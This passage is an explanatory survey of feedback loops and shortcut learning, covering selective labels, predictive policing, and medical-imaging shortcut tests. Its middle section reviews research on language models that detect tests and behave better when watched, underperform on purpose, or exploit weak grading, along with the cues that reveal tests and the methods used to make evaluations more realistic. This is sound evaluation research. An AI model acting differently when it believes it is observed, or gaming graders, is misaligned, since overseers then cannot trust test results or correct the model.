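This works only if the training data separate the effect of position from the item's appeal. If A always appeared first and B always fifth, the data wouldn't show whether B got few clicks because of its position or because few people wanted it. Shuffling some results would provide the missing comparisons, and this usually makes the results only slightly worse if the items are close in quality.

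### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Data on bail and lending decisions are missing some outcomes. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants release, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes such data as selectively labeled, because past decisions determine which outcomes the data include.

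Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical records, but the judge can see that 500 of them have family in court. If released, 10% of those with family there would fail to return, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases 90% of the first group and 20% of the second:

| | Defendants | Released | Released and failed to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family in court | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| No family in court | 500 | 100 | 40 |
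| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 85 |

A model trained on the released defendants predicts that 15% (85 out of 550) will fail to return. It is well calibrated on any test set of released defendants. If a court used the model to justify releasing everyone, 25% would fail to return.

The missing outcomes also hide mistaken rejections. A bank's records show the loss when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so retraining can't correct the mistake of rejecting someone who would have.

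Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a test called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 180 of them fail to return. The researchers use the model's scores to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 and treat them as jailed. If 50 of those 100 failed to return, 800 releases and 130 failures remain. A stricter judge who released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants and had 150 failures would have done worse than the model.

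The comparison requires that the judges handle similar cases. It also says nothing about defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expands the training data with cases on which experts agree, treating their agreement as a sign that they are right. This fills a gap left by contraction, but if all the experts share a mistaken belief, the model will learn it as fact.

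### Patrols and crime records

Police records have a related problem, because officers find more offences in the places they patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but the police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. A program sends an extra patrol each day to the district with more recorded offences, and that patrol finds one offence. After 100 days, the records show 160 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. The first district's share has grown from 60% to 80%, although both districts have the same amount of drug crime.

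Lum and Isaac published a simulation of this loop in 2016, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group summarises in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a crime-mapping program, to 2010 reports of drug crime in Oakland, California. Science News reports that, in the simulation, biased records could lead to policing that unfairly targets minorities and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

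The researchers estimated where drug crime really happened from where people live, although people also buy and sell drugs away from home. HRDAG responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the reported incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. HRDAG adds that the feedback loop doesn't depend on these estimates. If police find additional crime where the algorithm sends them, the algorithm will send them there more often, and even representative data will become unrepresentative.

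That conclusion depends on whether extra patrols increase the number of recorded offences. If patrols mainly deterred crime, recorded offences could fall in the targeted district and the feedback would reverse, as it does when medical warnings succeed.

### Holding out a random share of cases

The most direct way to break a feedback loop is to choose some cases at random and handle them without the model. A hospital could still calculate scores for the patients it chose but hide them from staff. These patients would receive ordinary care, including any treatment doctors chose without the model's warning.

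Suppose the low-blood-pressure model flags 1,000 patients and the hospital hides the scores of a random 100. Of those 100, 40 develop low blood pressure, compared with 135 (15%) of the other 900. The hospital learns that the model's prediction of 40% was right and that the warnings reduced the risk by 25 percentage points. It can also retrain the model on the patients whose scores were hidden, because the model did not influence their outcomes. With only 100 patients, the 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a small holdout may take a long time to provide enough data.

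Storing every prediction is useful, but it can't replace hiding some scores at random. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a model affects a person's outcome only through its prediction about that person. Even in these cases, stored predictions aren't enough to measure the effect if the model always gives the same prediction to patients with the same features, because the records then contain no similar patients who received different predictions. Hiding scores at random creates a comparison group of similar patients whose scores weren't shown.

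A holdout can also harm patients. In the example, about 25 of the 100 developed low blood pressure that a warning would have prevented. Before the trial, nobody knew whether the warnings would help, and they might have done harm, as in the radiotherapy example. Once the hospital has good evidence that the warnings prevent serious harm, it would be hard to justify hiding them just to keep the training data clean. Hospitals then have to rely on records of who received a warning and on estimates that require causal assumptions.

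van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomized trials, in which chance decides which hospitals, wards or teams use the model. This avoids asking a doctor to use the scores for one patient and ignore them for the next, when what the doctor learns from one could affect the care of both. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are often expensive, complicated or unethical. They can also take several years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough to make the model out of date.

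Random choice is easier to defend when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. If a hospital has too few ECMO machines, it could offer some by lottery to patients below the 10% threshold. It would then learn that 30% of the group in the example survive with ECMO. A bank can similarly approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though a loan that someone can't repay also hurts the borrower.

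Randomly releasing bail defendants whom a judge considers dangerous puts others at risk without their consent, and randomly jailing defendants who would otherwise go free deprives them of their liberty. Courts can instead learn from existing differences between judges, as the contraction method does. Police can randomize more easily, by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places and using what they find to check the program's map.

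## Language models that respond to signs of being tested

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on tasks they construct. For instance, they might write a scenario in which an assistant could finish a job sooner by ignoring a warning, and reward the model for heeding the warning. Before release, they test the model on similar scenarios and hope that the results carry over to real conversations.

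Conversations constructed to test a model often show signs of being artificial. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that its more powerful models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. These signs are process features because they reflect how an evaluator built the conversation rather than what a user needs.

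Training can make a model's good behaviour depend on signs of being tested. If every rewarded scenario looks constructed, a model that heeds warnings only in conversations that look constructed earns the same reward as one that always heeds them. Tests that resemble the training examples can't show which rule the model learned, as with Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons. A model can learn the narrower rule without any intention to deceive.

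Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* both for a language model's ability to tell that it is being tested and for its tendency to say so. A model can do both and still behave as it would in real use, so evaluation awareness alone does not show that a model behaves differently when tested.

### How a test can understate a risk

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of all other conversations. "Recognises" here means only that the model's behaviour depends on the signs of a test. In 1,000 tests, the counts are:

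| | Tests | Cases of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 800 | 0 |
| Not recognised | 200 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 4 |

The rate is 0.4% in the test and 2% in real use, where nothing looks like a test. Over a million conversations, the developer would expect 4,000 cases and get 20,000. Running more tests would only make the estimate of 0.4% more precise.

If a model behaves well in the share s of tests that it recognises and misbehaves at a rate r in all other conversations, the misbehaviour rate measured in tests is (1 − s) × r. The measured rate can therefore fall while the real rate rises. For example, a model that recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 2% of other conversations has a measured rate of 0.4%. If the next version recognised 95% of tests and misbehaved in 4% of other conversations, the measured rate would halve to 0.2% even though the real rate had doubled.

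Evaluators could discard the tests in which the model writes that it is being tested. If it does so in half of the 800 tests it recognises, they would discard 400 and find 4 cases among the remaining 600, a rate of 0.67%, which is still only a third of the true rate. Even if they could identify all 800, the other 200 might not represent real use, because the crudest scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to provoke misbehaviour.

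Tests can also overstate a risk. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of dangerous abilities, however, a model may underperform on purpose and so appear less capable than it is, as O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*.

### Classifying transcripts

The most direct way to measure a model's ability to recognize tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and others did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives the human AUROC as about 0.92.

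For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues collected 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

Smaller models do worse. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models with publicly available weights on chat transcripts from the 2025 benchmark. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.07.

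All these figures measure what a model can detect when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would detect unprompted, and note that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

### Saying that it is in a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can count how often this reasoning mentions a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

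In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models came to reason more about grading and oversight during training meant to improve their capabilities. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. Safety training on constructed scenarios therefore can't be the only cause, and rewarding a model for solving tasks may be enough to cause the increase.

Training on test-like scenarios may still add to the effect. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios very similar to those in one set of tests. On that set, the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. The essay calls this a feedback loop, because training on tests makes later tests less reliable.

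Reports differ on whether 2026 models mention tests more often than earlier models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic writes that the model did so significantly more often. Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. However, the newer model may recognise just as many tests and mention fewer of them.

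How often evaluators detect evaluation awareness also depends on how much of the model's reasoning they can read. Some developers show outsiders only a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds clear evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The model had talked about being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

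### Acting differently

The simplest experiment changes what a model reads about its situation but keeps the task the same. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment of this kind by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. Models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

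This shows that some models respond to an explicit statement about monitoring. It is weaker evidence about tests in which nobody mentions monitoring and the model has only indirect signs to rely on.

Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models and had another model judge the replies. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, but adding that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2%. These results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models simply behave better in tests. Perhaps any remark that stresses the stakes makes these models more careful. The models that were best at classifying transcripts were also the least affected by such changes in wording.

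*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a scenario designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

The same post describes a case similar to the invented one above. Across a benchmark of such scenarios, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. On an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 did exploit them, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. The work took a couple of days, the one-line experiment used a single scenario, and peralice calls all of it very tentative.

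Another approach is to edit the model's reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted mentions of a test from the model's reasoning. When they inserted such mentions into reasoning that had lacked them, misbehaviour decreased. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, because the researchers chose which reasoning to change. Neither edit changed the behaviour completely. The speaker suggests that several considerations may have influenced the model, or that some awareness may have remained after the visible text was deleted.

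### Matched tests and real use

None of these experiments observed real use. OpenAI came closer in a study published in November 2026, which Infobae describes. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen took a test of whether models respect warnings and matched it with comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They compared six models:

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
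| Reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Respected the warning | 10.2–37.4 points less often | More often |

All six models did worse in the test, so in this case the test overstated the risk. The researchers attribute the results to what the model identified as the test's aim. When it correctly identified the aim in its reasoning as respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded in 22.8%. A model guarding against hidden instructions might well ignore a genuine warning.

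The explanation is plausible but not proven, since clearer scenarios could have made both the aim and the warning easier to identify. The matching was also approximate, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge, so any remaining difference between the test and the Codex cases could contribute to the gap. Still, it is the most direct comparison of the kind needed to test the invented case, and its result was in the opposite direction from that case.

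Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 describes the effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour so far as "modest". For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review each audit transcript, and scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that signs of awareness were connected to a specific choice by the model, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

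cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely addresses how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection seems right. A reader who wants to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour can't do so from the 43%, because it doesn't show whether the affected choices became better or worse.

### Detecting tests or detecting formats

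Test transcripts differ from real ones in many ways besides their purpose. Benchmarks contain many multiple-choice questions and neatly written word problems, while real users' messages are often long and loosely organized. A model that accurately tells the two apart may be responding to the layout, much as a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays may respond to the chest drains used to treat them.

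The same doubt applies to *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes on 15 models and found that evaluation awareness grew steadily with model size. But if a probe tracks format, this result may instead mean that larger models represent format more clearly.

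Devbunova tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. She trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real users' prompts, after matching the two sets for length. She then applied it to two unusual kinds of text: real prompts rewritten in benchmark format, and conversational lines from a dialogue test. A second probe was trained on all four kinds. The share that each probe classified as tests was:

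| | Usual training | Trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test lines | 0% | 100% |
| Real prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Real prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect benchmark format. Rewriting real prompts in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on its output.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between tests and real use, but this may be too strong. All the conversational test lines came from one dataset, and she checked the probe on further examples from the same sources. The probe could have learned to recognise the sources, which would be another shortcut. Her conclusion would be more convincing if the probe still worked on conversational tests from a new source.

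Nayan and colleagues tested the models themselves on the same four kinds of text. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. The AUROC for one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and for Llama 3.1 it fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Much of these models' apparent ability to recognize tests was therefore an ability to recognize formats.

However, the models' internal representations may reflect more than format. On a different set of questions, rewording the text badly disrupted some models' answers about whether it came from a test, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The rewording preserved the meaning, so the probe could have relied on subject matter.

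Models' ratings of how real a transcript looks also depend on who wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models each write and judge transcripts of real coding work. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. A benchmark whose real transcripts come mostly from one company's models can therefore rank the judges differently from one that mixes companies. The wording of the questions also affects the results, and using one fixed set for every model lowered some AUROCs by up to 0.08.

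Different measures of awareness may not agree with each other. Heidari and colleagues compared probes with stated awareness in six open models. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, but the correlation between a prompt's probe score and the model's statements never exceeded 0.19. The correlations may have been low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs.

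A test understates the risk from a model if the model behaves better because of some feature of the test prompts that real users' prompts rarely have. This holds whether the model is responding to "this is a test" or to "this is a multiple-choice question", but the remedy differs. Changing the layout fixes a dependence on layout, but not a dependence on a subtler sign that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

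### Making tests look more like real use

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the assistant's last reply and having the new model write it, so that the user's words are genuine. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them, and replacing up to nine messages did not remove the effect. Agents are harder to test this way because the evaluator usually has to simulate their tools. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in the simulated results can reveal a test even when the conversation is real.

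Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make invented scenarios more realistic. They started from Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and the surroundings while another model responds. Their method adds three steps before each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor drafts four possible moves.
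2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft for anything that looks artificial, and the auditor revises it, twice over.
3. The copy compares the results in pairs and picks the one most like real use.

To measure realism, they showed the tested model a finished audit alongside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half of the time. The actual shares were:

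| Tested model | Ordinary audits | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The audits became more realistic but remained easy to spot. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because copies of the same model chose the moves and judged the result. For programming tasks, the researchers also placed the tested model inside the software that real programmers use. That raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but left the other four models at 3% or less.

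The more the auditor revised its moves to make them realistic, the further it drifted from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. An evaluator could end up with a convincing conversation in which the model never faces the relevant choice.

In these audits, scores for worrying conduct also rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. The study can't separate the effect of lower awareness from the effect of the new scenarios, which were also longer, subtler and more gradual, so the rises don't establish that awareness had been suppressing misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6, for example, often went along with harm embedded in routine work, but it had refused in the ordinary audits, where the harm was stated openly.

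### Changing the internal representation

Evaluators can change the model's internal activity instead of rewriting the scenario. In *activation steering*, they find a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use, then shift the activations along it while the model responds. If the model misbehaves more when steered towards "real use", the ordinary test may have understated the risk.

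*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's report of an experiment that suppressed the model's representations of being in a test. This modestly increased some kinds of undesired behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on others. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse attempts. It would then do this in real conversations too, and suppressing the representations would make it look worse than it is.

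Steering can also change behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for neurons that are unusually active or inactive when a model writes about being tested. Holding 5,000 of them at their normal level cut the share of responses with such statements from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

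The loss of statements about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, which also occurred in responses that had never mentioned a test. About half of the fall was a direct effect, because the same neurons also push the model towards refusing. The fall therefore doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it was in a test, though the rest of it could involve awareness that the model didn't put into words.

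Nayan and colleagues' steering experiment had the opposite result from Anthropic's. Llama 3.1 complied with fewer harmful requests when they steered it towards "real use", and with more when they steered it towards "test". The shift was 7.5 percentage points, and steering in random directions did not reproduce it. The two experiments used very different models, so both results may be right. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a steered model shows how the original would behave in use, or even whether the ordinary test overestimated or underestimated the original's safety.

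## Tests for whether a model relies on a shortcut

A network can encode a feature without relying on it. The feature is *encoded* if researchers can recover it from the network's internal representation, and the network *relies on* it if changing the feature would change the output. For example, an X-ray network's internal representation may reveal a patient's sex even if sex doesn't affect the diagnosis. Similarly, a probe can find signs of a test in a language model's activations even if the model's answers don't depend on them.

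### Recoverable does not mean used

To test whether a trained network encodes a characteristic such as sex, researchers usually freeze the network and train a new final layer to predict that characteristic. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why success doesn't prove that the network relies on the characteristic to predict disease. For example, a network might have two internal features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently, follow the same bell curve, and produce a disease score of x₁ + x₂. If the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the patient's sex, a new final layer can recover sex perfectly, although the disease score carries no information about it. Failure to recover sex is more informative, because the original final layer could hardly have used information that the features don't contain.

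Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 characteristics, they subtracted from a network's features whatever a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained a simple classifier to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. These are averages over six networks:

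| Characteristic | AUROC for recovering it | Fall in AUROC for findings after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover but made almost no difference. How strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in these falls, and how strongly it was encoded added very little to that explanation.

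But the subtraction removes only linear traces. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91, so a network with a more complex final stage might use that information.

Encoding a feature can still be a warning that a model relies on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 networks on tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several networks' representations grouped the images more by centre than by biology, and in experiments that tied centre to label, greater access to technical cues was associated with more errors. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that encoding patient characteristics leads to unequal performance between groups. In contrast, Kim and colleagues found that subtracting race reduced the gap in AUROC between racial groups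 only from 0.071 to 0.070. These last two studies may not conflict, since the first trained whole networks for each disease and the second trained only simple classifiers on frozen networks.

### Varying how strongly a feature is encoded

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose changing the encoding and watching what happens to the predictions. Their test has four steps:

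1. Add a second output to the disease network that predicts the suspected feature, such as age.
2. Train many copies, some with a reward for encoding age and others with a penalty, at different strengths.
3. For each copy, measure how well a new final layer can recover age, how well the copy detects the disease, and how much its error rates vary with patients' age.
4. Check whether the copies that encode age more strongly also have more unequal error rates.

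The researchers trained 125 copies to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. They then repeated the test on images selected to strengthen or remove the association between age and effusion:

| Training images | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Mean AUROC | Correlation between error in recovering age and unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (p = 0.22) |
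| Original | 3 years | 0.882 | −0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.901 | −0.67 (p < 0.001) |

A negative correlation means that copies with less information about age had more equal error rates. The test found a strong effect where the researchers had planted a shortcut and no significant effect where they had removed it. The biased images produced the highest AUROC and the least fair models.

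Among copies of the model from which age could be recovered to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. Measuring only how well the copies encoded age would have missed this difference.

Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in a model for detecting enlarged hearts, and some of the copies were fairer than the original without being less accurate. The result was different for acne in a skin model. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But making it encode age more or less strongly had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The researchers conclude that the unfairness doesn't seem to come from a shortcut, and suggest that a disease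 may look different in different groups. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as detecting a shortcut in the original effusion data.

One test for shortcuts compares copies of a model that differ in how strongly they encode a feature, such as a patient's age. To test whether a model relies on the presence of a drain, a developer could use that as the feature instead and compare the copies' error rates in patients with and without a drain. The test shows whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is. It can miss a shortcut that harms every group equally, and it is unreliable if the copies encode the feature to similar degrees.

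### Training on process features alone

A process-only baseline requires no access to the model being tested. The developer trains a second model on the same patients and prediction times, but gives it only features such as test orders, the hour of each order and the patient's ward. The model of hospital charges by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues is close to such a baseline.

The baseline shows how much performance process features could supply, but not whether the full model relies on them. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.80 and the full model 0.84, process features don't necessarily supply all but 0.04 of the full model's performance, because the full model could have reached 0.84 entirely from blood results and vital signs. The evidence of reliance would be stronger if, among patients who never developed the condition, those with high scores from the baseline also had high scores from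 the full model, even when their measurements were similar to other patients'.

A baseline near 0.5 is reassuring evidence only about the features it included. A developer who gave the baseline the number of blood tests but not their timing would have missed much of the information that Agniel and colleagues found in such tests.

For images, a developer can train a baseline on the scanner, hospital and date, or on X-rays with the lungs blacked out. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* notes that networks can distinguish chest X-rays from different hospitals, so leaving the hospital's name out of a network's inputs doesn't remove that information.

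### Knee X-rays, beans and beer

A negative control keeps the inputs but replaces the target with something the inputs shouldn't reveal. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published one in 2024 to show how easily networks learn shortcuts. Witherspoon describes the study in *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025). The researchers used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 people from five sites. From the X-rays alone, they trained one ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict who avoided refried beans and another to predict who avoided beer. The labels came from what people reported when they joined an arthritis study.

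The AUROC, which is different from the share of people classified correctly, was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers attribute these results to shortcuts, such as differences between X-ray machines and sites, rather than to signs in the knee of what people eat and drink.

When the team removed variables such as the machine's manufacturer or the site, the networks picked up other subtle patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, says the attempts to eliminate these influences were only marginally successful. Hill says that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

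Some of the information may have come from the knees. If beer drinking varies with sex, age or weight, and an X-ray gives clues to these, a network could predict it better than chance without any information about the equipment. The published AUROCs don't show how much each source contributed.

The study also doesn't show that networks for detecting arthritis rely on the same cues. According to Health Imaging, the researchers say that a network's ability to learn such variables shows only that a shortcut is possible. Their result is a good reason to doubt a claimed discovery of a new medical sign in X-rays when the only evidence is an AUROC of about 0.7.

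If a model fails to predict a negative control's target, the dataset may still contain shortcuts for predicting other targets. For example, the year an X-ray was taken might be unrelated to whether the patient eats beans but closely related to the diagnosis.

### Removing or masking an input

A developer can remove a suspected feature and retrain the model, as Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues did when they dropped ventilator use from their model of intensive care admission. The new AUROC measures how well a model can predict without that feature. If the AUROC barely changes, either the feature added little or other inputs contain the same information. In both cases, the original model may have relied heavily on the feature. The new model may still use shortcuts, as the knee networks show.

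The alternative is to mask the feature in the test data and run the existing model again. This tests that model more directly, but the mask can itself change the output. If a developer covers a chest drain with a black rectangle, the model receives a kind of image that was not in its training data. The developer can check for this effect by covering an equally large area elsewhere and seeing whether the output changes as much. The rectangle may also hide part of the lung's edge, which a good detector should use.

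Deleting a lactate order from a hospital record but leaving the result creates a record that couldn't exist, so the model's response to it may not indicate how it handles real patients' records.

### Scoring within groups

If the suspected feature is the same for everyone in a group, it can't help a model rank patients within that group. This is why several of the X-ray studies reported AUROC separately for collapsed lungs with and without drains. The test needs only the model's scores and a label for the feature.

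A high AUROC within each group shows that the model uses something besides the feature. It does not show that the model ignores the feature. Suppose a detector gives each patient a score for the appearance of the lung and adds five points if there is a drain:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 |
| No collapsed lung | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 |

Within each column, the patient with the collapsed lung has the higher score, so both AUROCs are 1. But the undrained patient with a collapsed lung scores 7, while the drained patient without a collapsed lung scores 8. A hospital that treated the patients with the highest scores first would treat these two in the wrong order.

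*DDxBasis* (2026) tests for reliance on a shortcut by comparing AUROC when the suspected feature points towards the right answer with AUROC when it points towards the wrong one. In the example, the detector scores a drained collapsed lung above an undrained healthy one (12 against 3), but wrongly scores an undrained collapsed lung below a drained healthy one (7 against 8). Kina and Petersen's easy and hard comparisons work the same way.

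For a chest X-ray classifier, this gap in AUROC was 0.225 for view position, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Gaps for three other features were below 0.05, a limit the researchers had set before looking at the results. One of those features was whether doctors had removed a skin lesion or only followed it up.

A performance gap can also arise when the model doesn't rely on the feature. If patients X-rayed in bed have more advanced disease than those who can stand, their disease may be easier to see. The comparison would then reflect differences in difficulty as well as view position.

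### Matching patients

Matching extends the comparison to several features at once. To test a hip-fracture detector, a developer could pair each patient who has a fracture with one who doesn't but was X-rayed on the same scanner at a similar hour. The scanner and the time of the X-ray helped predict fractures in the study by Badgeley and others, but they no longer help in matched pairs.

Glocker and colleagues used a related method, resampling, to investigate differences between racial groups. Their network was meant to identify chest X-rays with no abnormal finding, and they set its threshold for an overall false-positive rate of 20%. In a Boston dataset, the rate was 25% for Black patients, who were more often healthy and a few years younger on average than White patients. After they resampled the test set to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, the rate for Black patients fell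 to 21%.

Most of that difference therefore seems to have come from the mix of patients in the test. A network trained on CheXpert, a different collection, also had a false-positive rate of 25% for Black patients in the original Boston test, which supports this explanation. For pleural effusion, however, the rate for Black patients rose only from 15% to 16% after resampling, still well below the target of 20%.

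Matching can't control for anything missing from the records. It can also remove legitimate information if the disease affects one of the matched features. A broken hip sends people to the emergency department, so matching on emergency admission would compare patients who have broken hips with others who have just been injured. That might be a fair test of a detector used in an emergency department, but it is harder than the task the detector would face elsewhere. Close matching also discards patients, which makes the estimates less precise.

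### Editing one feature at a time

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a feature is to change only that feature and see whether the output changes. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes such a test with a planted shortcut. The researchers wrote the word PNEUMONIA in the top-left corner of every abnormal chest X-ray before training a network. They then used a program that edits an image to change the network's answer. To change the answer from normal to abnormal, the program edited only the top-left corner. Deleting the word from an abnormal image was enough to change the answer to normal.

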